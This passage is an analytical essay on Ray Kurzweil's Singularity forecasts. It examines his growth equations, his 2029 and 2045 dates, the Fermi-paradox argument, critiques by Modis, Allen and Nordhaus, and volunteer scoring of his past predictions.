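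The argument shows that any exact boundary would be arbitrary, but not that the two ends are alike. Night differs from day even though there is no exact moment at dusk when one becomes the other. Kurzweil also argues from descent, saying that future machines will come out of a civilisation that already consists of people and machines. That is a reasonable use of the word "human", but it would apply equally to machines that cared nothing for people, so calling the result human doesn't settle whether people should welcome it.

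Kurzweil uses an invented conversation to consider the place of unenhanced people. Molly, a woman from 2004, talks with Kurzweil and with George, a machine intelligence from 2048. George offers to look after everything for her. When she asks what happens if she stays as she is, he promises to be devoted to her anyway and calls himself her "transcendent servant". Kurzweil expects the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage, and George goes further, calling it reverence. Molly concludes that she will be a revered pet. Her position is much like that of Bernal's unaltered people, who live in a zoo without knowing it.

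Molly then asks why anyone would let her go on using matter so inefficiently. Kurzweil replies that it would take almost none of the available resources, because the whole biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares keeping it to preserving the rainforest, but the comparison does not reassure Molly.

Preserving Molly's biosphere would take more matter than this reply suggests, because it needs a planet under it. By Kurzweil's own figures, the Earth is about 3.5% of the solar system's matter outside the Sun, again leaving out hydrogen and helium. The machines could still spare that much, but this protects Molly only if they want to keep her at all. Kurzweil expects that they will, but he describes no mechanism that would ensure it. He leaves the doubt unresolved in a later dialogue, where Molly asks whether the beings of the sixth epoch will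 see people as bacteria. George says that he doesn't see her that way, and a Molly from 2104 points out that George belongs only to the fifth. The Molly of 2004 then admits that she has seen some artistic patterns of mould and wiped them away.

Unenhanced people in this civilisation would be comfortable but powerless. Kurzweil is fairly open about this. He notes that some people want to stay unenhanced and keep their place at the top, and he does not think they can do both.

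### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps the six epochs and still places the Singularity around 2045. He says AI will bring people into the fifth epoch when it passes the Turing test, in which judges chatting by text can't tell the machine from a person. He still expects AI to pass the test by 2029.

Kurzweil now describes the fifth epoch more narrowly, as brain–computer interfaces that link the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. He expects this link in the 2030s. At first the artificial part would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 it would extend a person's mind many millions of times. In 2005 he had picked 2045 because he expected the artificial intelligence produced that year to be a billion times more powerful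 than all human intelligence. He has kept the date but shifted its meaning from the output of a civilisation towards the growth of individual minds.

Kurzweil also describes slower growth in computing, from computing power doubling about every year in the 2005 book to the computing power a dollar buys doubling about every sixteen months in the 2024 book. In the chapter that restates the epochs, he covers the sixth in a single sentence, in which intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible. He is also blunter about danger in the introduction, where he warns that human survival is in question if people fail to meet the challenges ahead.

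### Can a trend be a destiny?

Kurzweil's 2005 book describes a universe saturated with intelligence as the "ultimate destiny" of the Singularity. The evidence for this is mostly a trend in what people have achieved in computing so far. Lloyd remarks that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and will break down at some point.

Kurzweil agrees that Moore's law will end, but says that silicon chips are only the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators, and that engineers moved to a new one whenever the old one stalled. He adds that two world wars barely affected the trend. This history is decent evidence that growth in computing can outlast a particular device. But it covers little more than a century, during which engineers could always get more material and money. The sixth epoch is about what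 happens when the material runs out, and Kurzweil himself expects exponential growth to "hit a wall" in the twenty-second century.

The word "destiny" also conflicts with his belief that the fate of the universe is a decision intelligence has yet to make. In 2002 he accepted that our successors might decide whether to go on expanding. If they can decide against it, saturation is something they might choose, and we can't infer from trends in computing that they will.

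*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* finds two persistent faults in the book. Kurzweil seems to pick examples that fit his law and leave out technologies that broke it. He also tells detailed stories, which make a forecast more vivid but less likely to come true. The sixth epoch needs human-level machines, a merger, self-copying nanobots, computation near the physical limits, a wish to expand, and travel at close to the speed of light. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones were in place, the chance of all six would be about 26%.

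Not everyone who expects a posthuman future in space shares Kurzweil's timetable. BBVA OpenMind's *interstellar travel and post humans*, by an astronomer, also suggests that our remote descendants may go beyond human limits, more likely far from Earth than on it. Its timescale is the six billion years the Sun has left, far longer than the two centuries Kurzweil has in mind.

### The speed of light

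How soon Kurzweil expects intelligence to saturate the universe depends heavily on whether anything can get around the speed of light. If nothing can, he says, saturation will take billions of years and reach only the part of the universe that signals from here can reach. If something can, he expects it to be complete by the end of the twenty-second century. In 2005 he said he would bet that something can, but he called this speculation and stressed that his forecasts for this century don't depend on it.

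One hope was that the speed of light might change. An analysis of an ancient natural nuclear reactor in West Africa suggested that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had shifted by 4.5 parts in 100 million over two billion years. The speed of light is only one of four constants that determine this number, so a different one may have changed. Even if the speed of light accounted for the whole shift, a signal from the star Vega, 25 light years away, would arrive only about 35 seconds sooner. Kurzweil replies that engineers often amplify subtle effects, but he offers no way to control this one, which they would need to do first.

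The other hope was wormholes, shortcuts through space that general relativity seems to permit. Physicists have worked out what it would take to hold one open, but nobody has observed one. Kurzweil mainly argues that a vastly greater intelligence will find a way if there is one. This may well be true, but it is no reason to think there is one. He argues similarly about computing limits, saying that a civilisation at 10⁴² calculations per second per kilogram will work out how to reach 10⁴³, and so on. Superior intelligence is a good reason to expect hard problems to be solved, but only if a solution is possible.

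### The argument from silent skies

For the universe to fill with *our* intelligence, nobody else can have got there first. Kurzweil argues that nobody has:

1. Suppose that many technological civilisations have arisen, as people who search for alien signals often assume.
2. They would have arisen at different times over billions of years, so most of those ahead of us would be ahead by millions of years or more.
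3. A civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from early machines to using the full power of its star and spreading outward.
4. We would notice civilisations like that.
5. We notice nothing.
6. So there are probably no such civilisations, and humanity is in the lead.

Kurzweil knows how uncertain the first step is. The usual tool is the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars in the galaxy by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. He gets 1,250,000 civilisations that use radio with one set of values, and 1.25 with a more cautious set.

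People who think there are many alien civilisations suggest that they might destroy themselves, hide, or leave for another universe. Kurzweil replies that billions of civilisations would be unlikely to all do the same thing. This is a good reply to explanations that depend on each civilisation's own choice, but not to the possibility that all of them meet the same obstacle. The most likely possibility of that kind is that step 3 is false. If growth levels off, or if nobody can travel between stars at anything like the speed of light, the galaxy could contain many civilisations and still look empty. The silence is therefore evidence against the combination of many civilisations and explosive growth. Kurzweil rejects the idea of many civilisations because he is already sure of explosive growth, but someone less sure could just as well reject explosive growth instead.

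Kurzweil also has to explain why humanity should be the first civilisation. He appeals to the anthropic principle, arguing that if we weren't here, we couldn't ask the question. But people in the thousandth civilisation could ask it too. His answer works only if an early civilisation would have used up the other planets before anyone else could evolve on them, which again assumes step 3.

Later work is divided in a similar way. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016) argues that the silence is unsurprising because broadcasts have reached a negligible part of the galaxy. This is a reasonable explanation for civilisations that stay at home and use radio, but not for the kind Kurzweil expects, which would have had ample time to reach us. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) combines the equation with a simple model of galactic colonisation and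 identifies the range of values for which the paradox holds strongly.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) comes closest to Kurzweil's conclusion, but doesn't rely on his premises. It criticises the use of single numbers in the Drake equation for factors that are uncertain by many powers of ten. Suppose there is an even chance that life starts easily, giving a thousand civilisations in the galaxy, and an even chance that it almost never starts, giving only ours. The average is about 500, which makes it seem strange that we have found no sign of others, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. With realistic ranges for every factor, the paper finds a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. Kurzweil may therefore be right that humanity has no rivals. But if the reason is that life is rare, the absence of other civilisations is no evidence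 about how fast a civilisation grows once it has computers.

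## How does Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil gets both dates by extending the trend in how much computing a dollar buys and comparing the result with an estimate of how much computing brains do. For 2029, he needs a single machine to match a single person, which takes software as well as hardware, so he adds a forecast about brain science. For 2045, he compares the computing power of one year's output of new computers with that of the whole human race. Both dates depend on what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

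Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) describes two feedback loops. Each stage of a technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On his reading, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

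### The equations

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns these loops into a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

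Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, whose solution is *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

The second loop adds the resources that people put into computing, *N*, which also grow exponentially: *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, so

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

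The percentage growth rate of *W* now includes *N*, so it rises with *N* instead of staying constant. The solution is *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)e^(*c*₄*t*)], an exponential inside an exponential, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

He then fits a curve of this type to the twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys,

*S* = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

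The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, a little over two years in 1950, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The 2045 date depends heavily on this shortening.

Kurzweil calls the assumption that *V* is proportional to *W* conservative, since a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply each other's effects. But the model is very sensitive at exactly this point. Suppose that d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a*. If *a* is greater than 1, the solution is

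*W* = [(*a* − 1)(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/(*a* − 1))

and knowledge becomes infinite at the finite date *T*. If *a* is less than 1, knowledge keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls forever. Only *a* = 1 gives a steady exponential. Kurzweil sets the infinite case aside because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the historical data look double exponential. Those are fair reasons, but they mean that the data support the law and the equations only describe it.

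The appendix gives another derivation of double exponential growth, based on the idea that a network of *n* users has a value proportional to *n* log *n*. This gives d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*, for which the book incorrectly prints the solution *W* = exp(e^*t*). Writing *u* for ln *W* turns the equation into d*u*/d*t* = 1 + *u*, so if *W* starts at 1, the solution is exp(e^*t* − 1). The correct values are smaller by a constant factor of about 2.7, and the growth is still double exponential.

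### A billion times all human brains

The calculation for 2045 takes up less than a page of the 2005 book. Kurzweil reasons as follows:

1. A brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ cps. That equals all human brains.
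3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps. The same yearly spending will then buy 10³⁵.
4. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives a billion.

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 because he expects a billionfold expansion of intelligence by then. He rules out the early 2030s because machines would only match humanity's capacity, which he does not consider a profound enough expansion.

Why a billion? AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs the calculation in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and finds no answer. A billionfold might work as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened. It doesn't explain why doubling the thinking capacity of the planet every year in the 2030s would leave history more or less intact. Kurzweil's own formula shows how the date moves with the threshold, if spending stays at a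 trillion dollars a year:

| Yearly output compared with all human brains | Needed per $1,000 (cps) | Year from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| A million times | 10²³ | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10²⁹ | 2055 |

The table also shows that the book is inconsistent. The appendix puts 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 "around the year 2049", while the main text puts it by the mid-2040s. For 2045, the formula gives only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, which would make that year's machines 24 million times as powerful as humanity, a fortieth of Kurzweil's figure.

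Raising the threshold a millionfold delays the date by only thirteen years, from 2042 to 2055. In one way this helps Kurzweil's case, because anyone who accepts the curve should expect something enormous around the middle of the century whichever multiple they prefer. Errors about the brain have a similarly small effect. If simulating a person took 10¹⁹ cps instead of 10¹⁶, the date at which $1,000 buys that much would slip from 2023 to about 2032.

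The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate. Going from 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s requires thirty doublings in roughly fourteen years, or one every five or six months, which is faster than even the formula predicts. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, while the formula predicts eleven for that year. At sixteen months per doubling, the billionfold increase would take forty years and arrive in the 2070s.

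AI Impacts lists some smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares the machines produced in a year with all the brains alive, when he should use the total stock of machines. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also infers that machines will be more powerful than people overall from particular advantages, such as accurate memory and the ability to share skills. But a machine could have both and still be worse than people at deciding what to do.

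The figures behind the 2024 book's test, a millionfold expansion of a person's intelligence, are at least consistent. Growing the artificial part of a mind from thousands of times the biological part to millions takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the slower rate. If the link to the brain arrives around 2032, that gives 2045. But the date then depends on when surgeons or nanobots can connect brains to computers, which trends in computer prices can't establish.

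### The argument for 2029

Human-level AI needs the right software, and Kurzweil accepts that fast hardware won't supply it. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same:

1. The resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, and databases of brain scans and models double in size about once a year.
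2. Researchers turn new data into working models with only a short delay.
3. So understanding of the brain is also growing exponentially, and effective models of every region will exist by the mid-2020s.
4. Engineers will then run the brain's methods on hardware that is already fast enough.
5. So machines will match the full range of human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

His evidence for the second step is a set of early successes. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had simulated part of the human hearing system, including five parallel pathways, and the simulation could locate and identify sounds in real time. Ted Berger's group at the University of Southern California had stimulated slices of rat hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, millions of times to learn which input produced which output. The group had then put the resulting model on a chip.

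These were real achievements, but they came from regions where researchers could measure inputs and outputs fairly directly. Kurzweil says that the cerebral cortex, which does most of what people call thinking, is the least understood part of the brain. Data also leads to understanding less reliably than he suggests. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, in 1986, and decades later they still couldn't fully simulate the worm's behaviour. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil argues software will improve quickly but never measures its progress in years or compares it with the hardware, so he hasn't shown that the two will be ready together.

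In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) describes reverse-engineering the brain as something like an existence proof. The brain shows that the software of intelligence is possible, and copying it is one sure way to produce that software, but engineers may find another way first. On this reading, the argument gives a latest date, which makes it harder to refute, but it still depends on brain science advancing on schedule.

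The 2024 book keeps 2029 but relies much more on deep learning than the 2005 book did. In deep learning, engineers train large networks of simplified artificial neurons on data. Kurzweil presents this as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but the engineers did not first model the brain region by region. He had also published the date in 1999, before the 2005 book. So 2029 may turn out to be a good forecast, but the 2005 derivation would deserve only part of the credit.

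### Milestones and hindsight

Kurzweil's best-known charts show major events from the beginning of life to the personal computer, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. When both axes use a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line. In the 2001 essay, he says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

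Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800. This difference matters less than the definition of a year of progress, which depends on which events one chooses to count.

Suppose a historian picks four major events, from about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before their own time. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which fall on a straight line on a log-log plot. A monk in 1500 who chose events this way would have found history accelerating towards 1500. People know more about the recent past and divide it more finely, so a list made with hindsight could show acceleration even if there were none.

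Kurzweil took the data for one of these charts from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis had combined twelve other sources with a list of his own. Using many lists protects against one person's eccentric choices, but not against a bias that all the authors share.

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) reanalysed the Modis list and found that it follows a hyperbola rather than an exponential. The number of milestones per year closely fits 2.054/(2029 − *t*), where *t* is the date (*R*² = 0.999), and this curve goes to infinity in 2029. Each milestone falls roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. A list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently gives 2027.

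The agreement is striking, but both men made their lists within a few years of each other, so a shared hindsight bias would give similar dates. Korotayev also cites a 1960 equation in which world population becomes infinite in about 2027. People are easier to count than milestones, and population did follow that curve for a long time, but its growth began to slow around 1970. Korotayev expects a similar change in technology, with the calculated date marking the point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

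Kurzweil accepts some of this criticism. Kelly had cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who extended the line on the milestone chart into the future. In his 2006 reply, Kurzweil calls the extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic. He says the charts show only that change has accelerated. If so, they can't support 2045 or any other year, and the forecast has to depend on the computing data.

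### S-curves

In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. He complains that Kurzweil's book neither defines its terms precisely nor estimates its uncertainties, which is true of the 2045 calculation. He argues that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a limit. The standard equation is d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*M*), where *M* is the limit. When *x* has reached 1% of *M*, growth is still at 99% of the exponential rate, so someone looking at the early part of the curve can't tell that there is a limit.

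By this analysis, Modis places the peak rate of change at about 1990. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2013), he adds that the exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and that such milestones were already overdue. The expected number of milestones depends heavily on which curve is used. Korotayev's hyperbola, fitted to Modis's own list, gives about three for the twentieth century and about half of one for 2025.

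Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve but argues, as he does about Moore's law, that the series of technologies as a whole stays exponential. He also rejects the comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food. Technology draws on its own accumulated designs and on human ingenuity, both of which he regards as practically unlimited for this century.

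Modis, who has studied such chains of S-curves himself, answers in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) that slow periods separate one curve from the next. Kurzweil has the stronger argument for computing between 1900 and 2000, since his data show no long lull between technologies. But his date depends on doubling times continuing to shrink, and a modest lull in the 2030s would be enough to make it wrong.

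### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the most influential case against the software forecast in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that each advance in explaining a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows as understanding deepens. They called this the complexity brake and thought it especially strong for the brain. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains in some way, or building an equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

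Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, first complains that Allen appears not to have read the 2005 book, since the article cites only the 2001 essay. His more substantial answer is in the book, where he argues that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to between 30 and 100 million without the repetition. A little over half of that describes the brain, so the whole design is smaller than Microsoft Word. For instance, the genome specifies the cerebellum's basic wiring only once, and the growing brain repeats the pattern billions of times.

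This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that each of the brain's trillions of connections is separately designed, because the genome has no room for that, but it is a weaker reply to the complexity brake. A program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand, and a few lines of code can behave in ways nobody can predict. The genome also needs a living cell to read it and a developing body to carry out its instructions. Kurzweil argues that counting the cell's machinery would not change the order of magnitude. He may be right about the amount of information, but that would not make the brain any easier to understand.

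AI Impacts thinks that settling the dispute would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. Since then, though, developers have built capable general systems by training networks on huge amounts of data, which is closest to Allen and Greaves's third route. This weakens their argument, which depended on all three routes failing, more than Kurzweil's, which required only one to work.

### Research effort

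In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, more resources make progress faster. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested something close to this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the pace of Moore's law, now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If *N* in Kurzweil's equation represents research effort, the growth rate should have risen by the same factor, but it stayed about the same. The comparison isn't exact, because Kurzweil's *N* covers all spending on computing, but it suggests that growing effort has kept the pace steady rather than increased it.

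The model can account for this if it is changed slightly to d*W*/d*t* = *cRW*^*φ*, where *R* is research effort and *φ* is below 1 because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Over the period, chip density rose roughly a millionfold while the effort needed rose eighteenfold, which makes *φ* about 0.8. Growth stays exponential only while *R* keeps rising, and it slows if the world runs short of engineers.

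But if machines do the research and *R* grows in proportion to *W*, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *cW*^1.8. Because the exponent is above 1, *W* would reach infinity at a finite date. The finding that looks worst for Kurzweil may therefore apply only while people do the research. Real chip research would not behave like the equation, because it also needs factories, materials and experiments, which extra computing speeds up only partly.

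### Can computing carry the economy with it?

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus examined that kind of bottleneck in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Suppose making a product takes equal amounts of time for calculation and physical work. Free, instant calculation would then double output at most, because the physical work would take as long as before. Runaway growth requires that people can keep substituting computing for labour and materials, or that consumers keep shifting their spending towards information fast enough for it to dominate the economy. Nordhaus derived several tests of this, such as whether capital's share of income is rising quickly. Most came out negative, and he concluded that the Singularity is not near.

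The historical record supports this doubt. By Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar improved more than a hundred-trillionfold between 1900 and 2000, while American output per person grew at around 2% a year, with no comparable acceleration. The Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), raised a similar doubt about biology in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He found Kurzweil unconvincing on biotechnology, a field whose results over the previous few decades had not impressed him.

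Kurzweil replies that everything important will eventually become information technology. He expected desktop factories in the 2020s that would make almost any product from cheap raw materials by rearranging molecules under computer control. If such factories existed, computing could replace most physical work and Nordhaus's bottleneck would largely disappear. The economic part of the forecast therefore depends on nanotechnology improving as fast as computing, and Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines provides no evidence that it will.

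## How well have Kurzweil's forecasts held up?

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, and many of the dates have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is the easiest of his books to check because it describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in enough detail for readers to mark each statement true or false. Kurzweil and his critics have both done this for 2009, with very different results.

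### The world of 2009

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 and that it was unfair to single out seven. He counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 out of 108, or 94%. In a longer self-assessment he credited himself with 127 out of 147 predictions, which is the source of the 86% that his admirers often quote.

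In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie found that Kurzweil's defence relied on generous readings. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he insisted that they were. Rennie cites a forecast in a 2008 market survey that by 2015 they would have only about a quarter of the memory market and about 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market. Kurzweil had also predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes. When Anissimov questioned this, Kurzweil answered that some of these displays existed and that he had never said they would be common.

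Rennie's best example comes from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, it was true but barely a prediction, because that was already happening in 2005, when people in the audience may well have had BlackBerrys in their pockets.

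In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Among the ratings from the nine people who answered his own call, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. The figures were 30% and 57% for a second group, recruited through a volunteering project called Youtopia. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

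### The world of 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements. They rated 12% true, about half false, and the rest in between.

| Year described | Who marked it | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | at most 14% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
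| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | about a quarter | about two thirds |

Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts were less accurate than his ten-year ones, as is probably true of most forecasters. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they marked false. His predictions about virtual reality and new kinds of hardware did especially badly. He had expected carbon nanotube circuits to be widespread by 2019, but chipmakers still used silicon. For 2009, he had predicted roads that controlled the cars and people wearing a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

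Kurzweil's forecasts about software held up better. He expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have predicted in 1999. He also expected speech recognition and live translation to be good enough for ordinary conversation. One reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that these forecasts came true only in the few years before 2020, and that nobody could have made them by extrapolating from the translation programs of 1999. This matters for the 2029 forecast, which is mainly about software.

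Some of Kurzweil's forecasts failed because he misjudged what people would choose to do, though he was roughly right about what technology would allow. He expected most teaching and most meetings to happen remotely by 2019. The necessary software had existed for years, but most teaching and meetings stayed in person until the pandemic moved them online for a while in 2020.

### How much can a percentage tell us?

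A score of 30% could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought it was well above chance, since most specific statements about the future turn out false, but he couldn't calculate what chance would be. It would be better to compare Kurzweil with other informed people who wrote down their expectations for 2009 and 2019 when he did, but nobody has a matching list.

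The total also depends on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. These are two separate predictions in Armstrong's list. The first failed and the second came true, so Kurzweil got half credit for a wrong idea, and a reader who expected roads to stay the same would have scored higher. Predictions can also fail together. If fifteen statements all assume that virtual reality is everywhere, one mistaken assumption loses fifteen points, so 105 statements amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

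These problems make it hard to say whether Kurzweil is better than other forecasters. They don't justify the 86%, because the volunteers judged the same vague wording and arrived at a much lower figure.

Kurzweil's defenders sometimes suggest that he is right about what will happen and merely early. This could mean that he is always about ten years early, or that things take about twice as long as he expects. Both versions give 2019 for the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009, so that evidence can't yet distinguish between them. For human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029, the first gives 2039 and the second 2059. The suggestion is also a little too convenient, because most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any list of plausible inventions will score better if the scorer waits.

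### The price of computing

The price of computing is a cleaner test because it can be measured without relying on judgement, and Kurzweil's dates depend on it. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* implies that the computing power a dollar buys would rise about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports a rise of 11,200-fold after inflation, about a twentieth of that, though he also writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

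Inflation doesn't explain the difference. Kurzweil doesn't say whether the dollars in the 2005 formula are adjusted for inflation. If they aren't, the shortfall grows to about thirtyfold, because American prices rose by more than half over the period.

A twentyfold shortfall is less dramatic than it sounds when the quantity doubles every year or so. By the formula, computing should have reached an 11,200-fold rise in about 2019, so after eighteen years the real trend was four years late. The shape of the curve matters more, because the 2045 date needs doubling times to keep shrinking. Kurzweil's 2024 book also gives the rise since 1959, which is 1.6 trillion-fold, and that makes it possible to compare two periods:

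| Period | Average doubling time, 2005 formula | Average doubling time, 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | 18 months | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 | 12 months | 16 months |

Growth did speed up, as the law of accelerating returns requires, but by less than the formula predicted. This is weak evidence either way, because Kurzweil uses the best machine he can find for each date and one unusual machine could shift the averages, but it does suggest that he was right about the direction. Steady exponential growth has continued even after several easy ways to speed up chips ran out, including raising clock speeds, which stalled in the mid-2000s. Many engineers would not have expected that.

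The formula also implies that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, or 1/200 of the predicted level. The card is up to sixteen times faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, but it still falls short by a factor of more than ten. At sixteen months per doubling, computing power would reach the predicted level between five and ten years late.

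This delay held AI back less than one might expect, because AI companies use computers that cost far more than $1,000. Kurzweil mentions a Google system from 2023 that performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 2,600 times his figure for a brain. He also reports that companies worldwide invested $189 billion in AI in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier. This rise in spending, the second of his feedback loops, made up for prices that fell more slowly than he had predicted.

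### Where the software came from

Engineers built the systems that now come closest to human-level AI by training large neural networks on data, not through the brain science that Kurzweil was counting on in 2005.

An engineer starts with a network of simple units whose connections have random strengths. The network answers an example, and a training program compares that answer with the right one and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of examples, the network can do things that nobody programmed or fully understands. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the right answer is whatever comes next. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks that a computer can check. The units are loosely modelled on neurons, but no step requires a brain scan.

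In 1964, while still at school, Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell, whose one-layer neural network, the Perceptron, could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this, though Rosenblatt hadn't tried it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that one-layer networks can't solve certain simple problems, and most of the funding for neural networks disappeared. Networks with many layers didn't have that limitation, but until the mid-2010s they needed more computing power and data than was practical. By Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys rose 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016.

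Kurzweil's 2005 argument was partly right that machine intelligence would advance as computing got cheaper, but wrong about how. He expected computing trends to provide the hardware needed by 2029 and neuroscience to provide the software. Cheap computing turned out to solve much of the software problem too, because with enough of it engineers could use training to find the software.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

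Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. If he wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

Alan Turing never said how long the conversations should last or who should judge them, so the two men had to write their own rules. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out:

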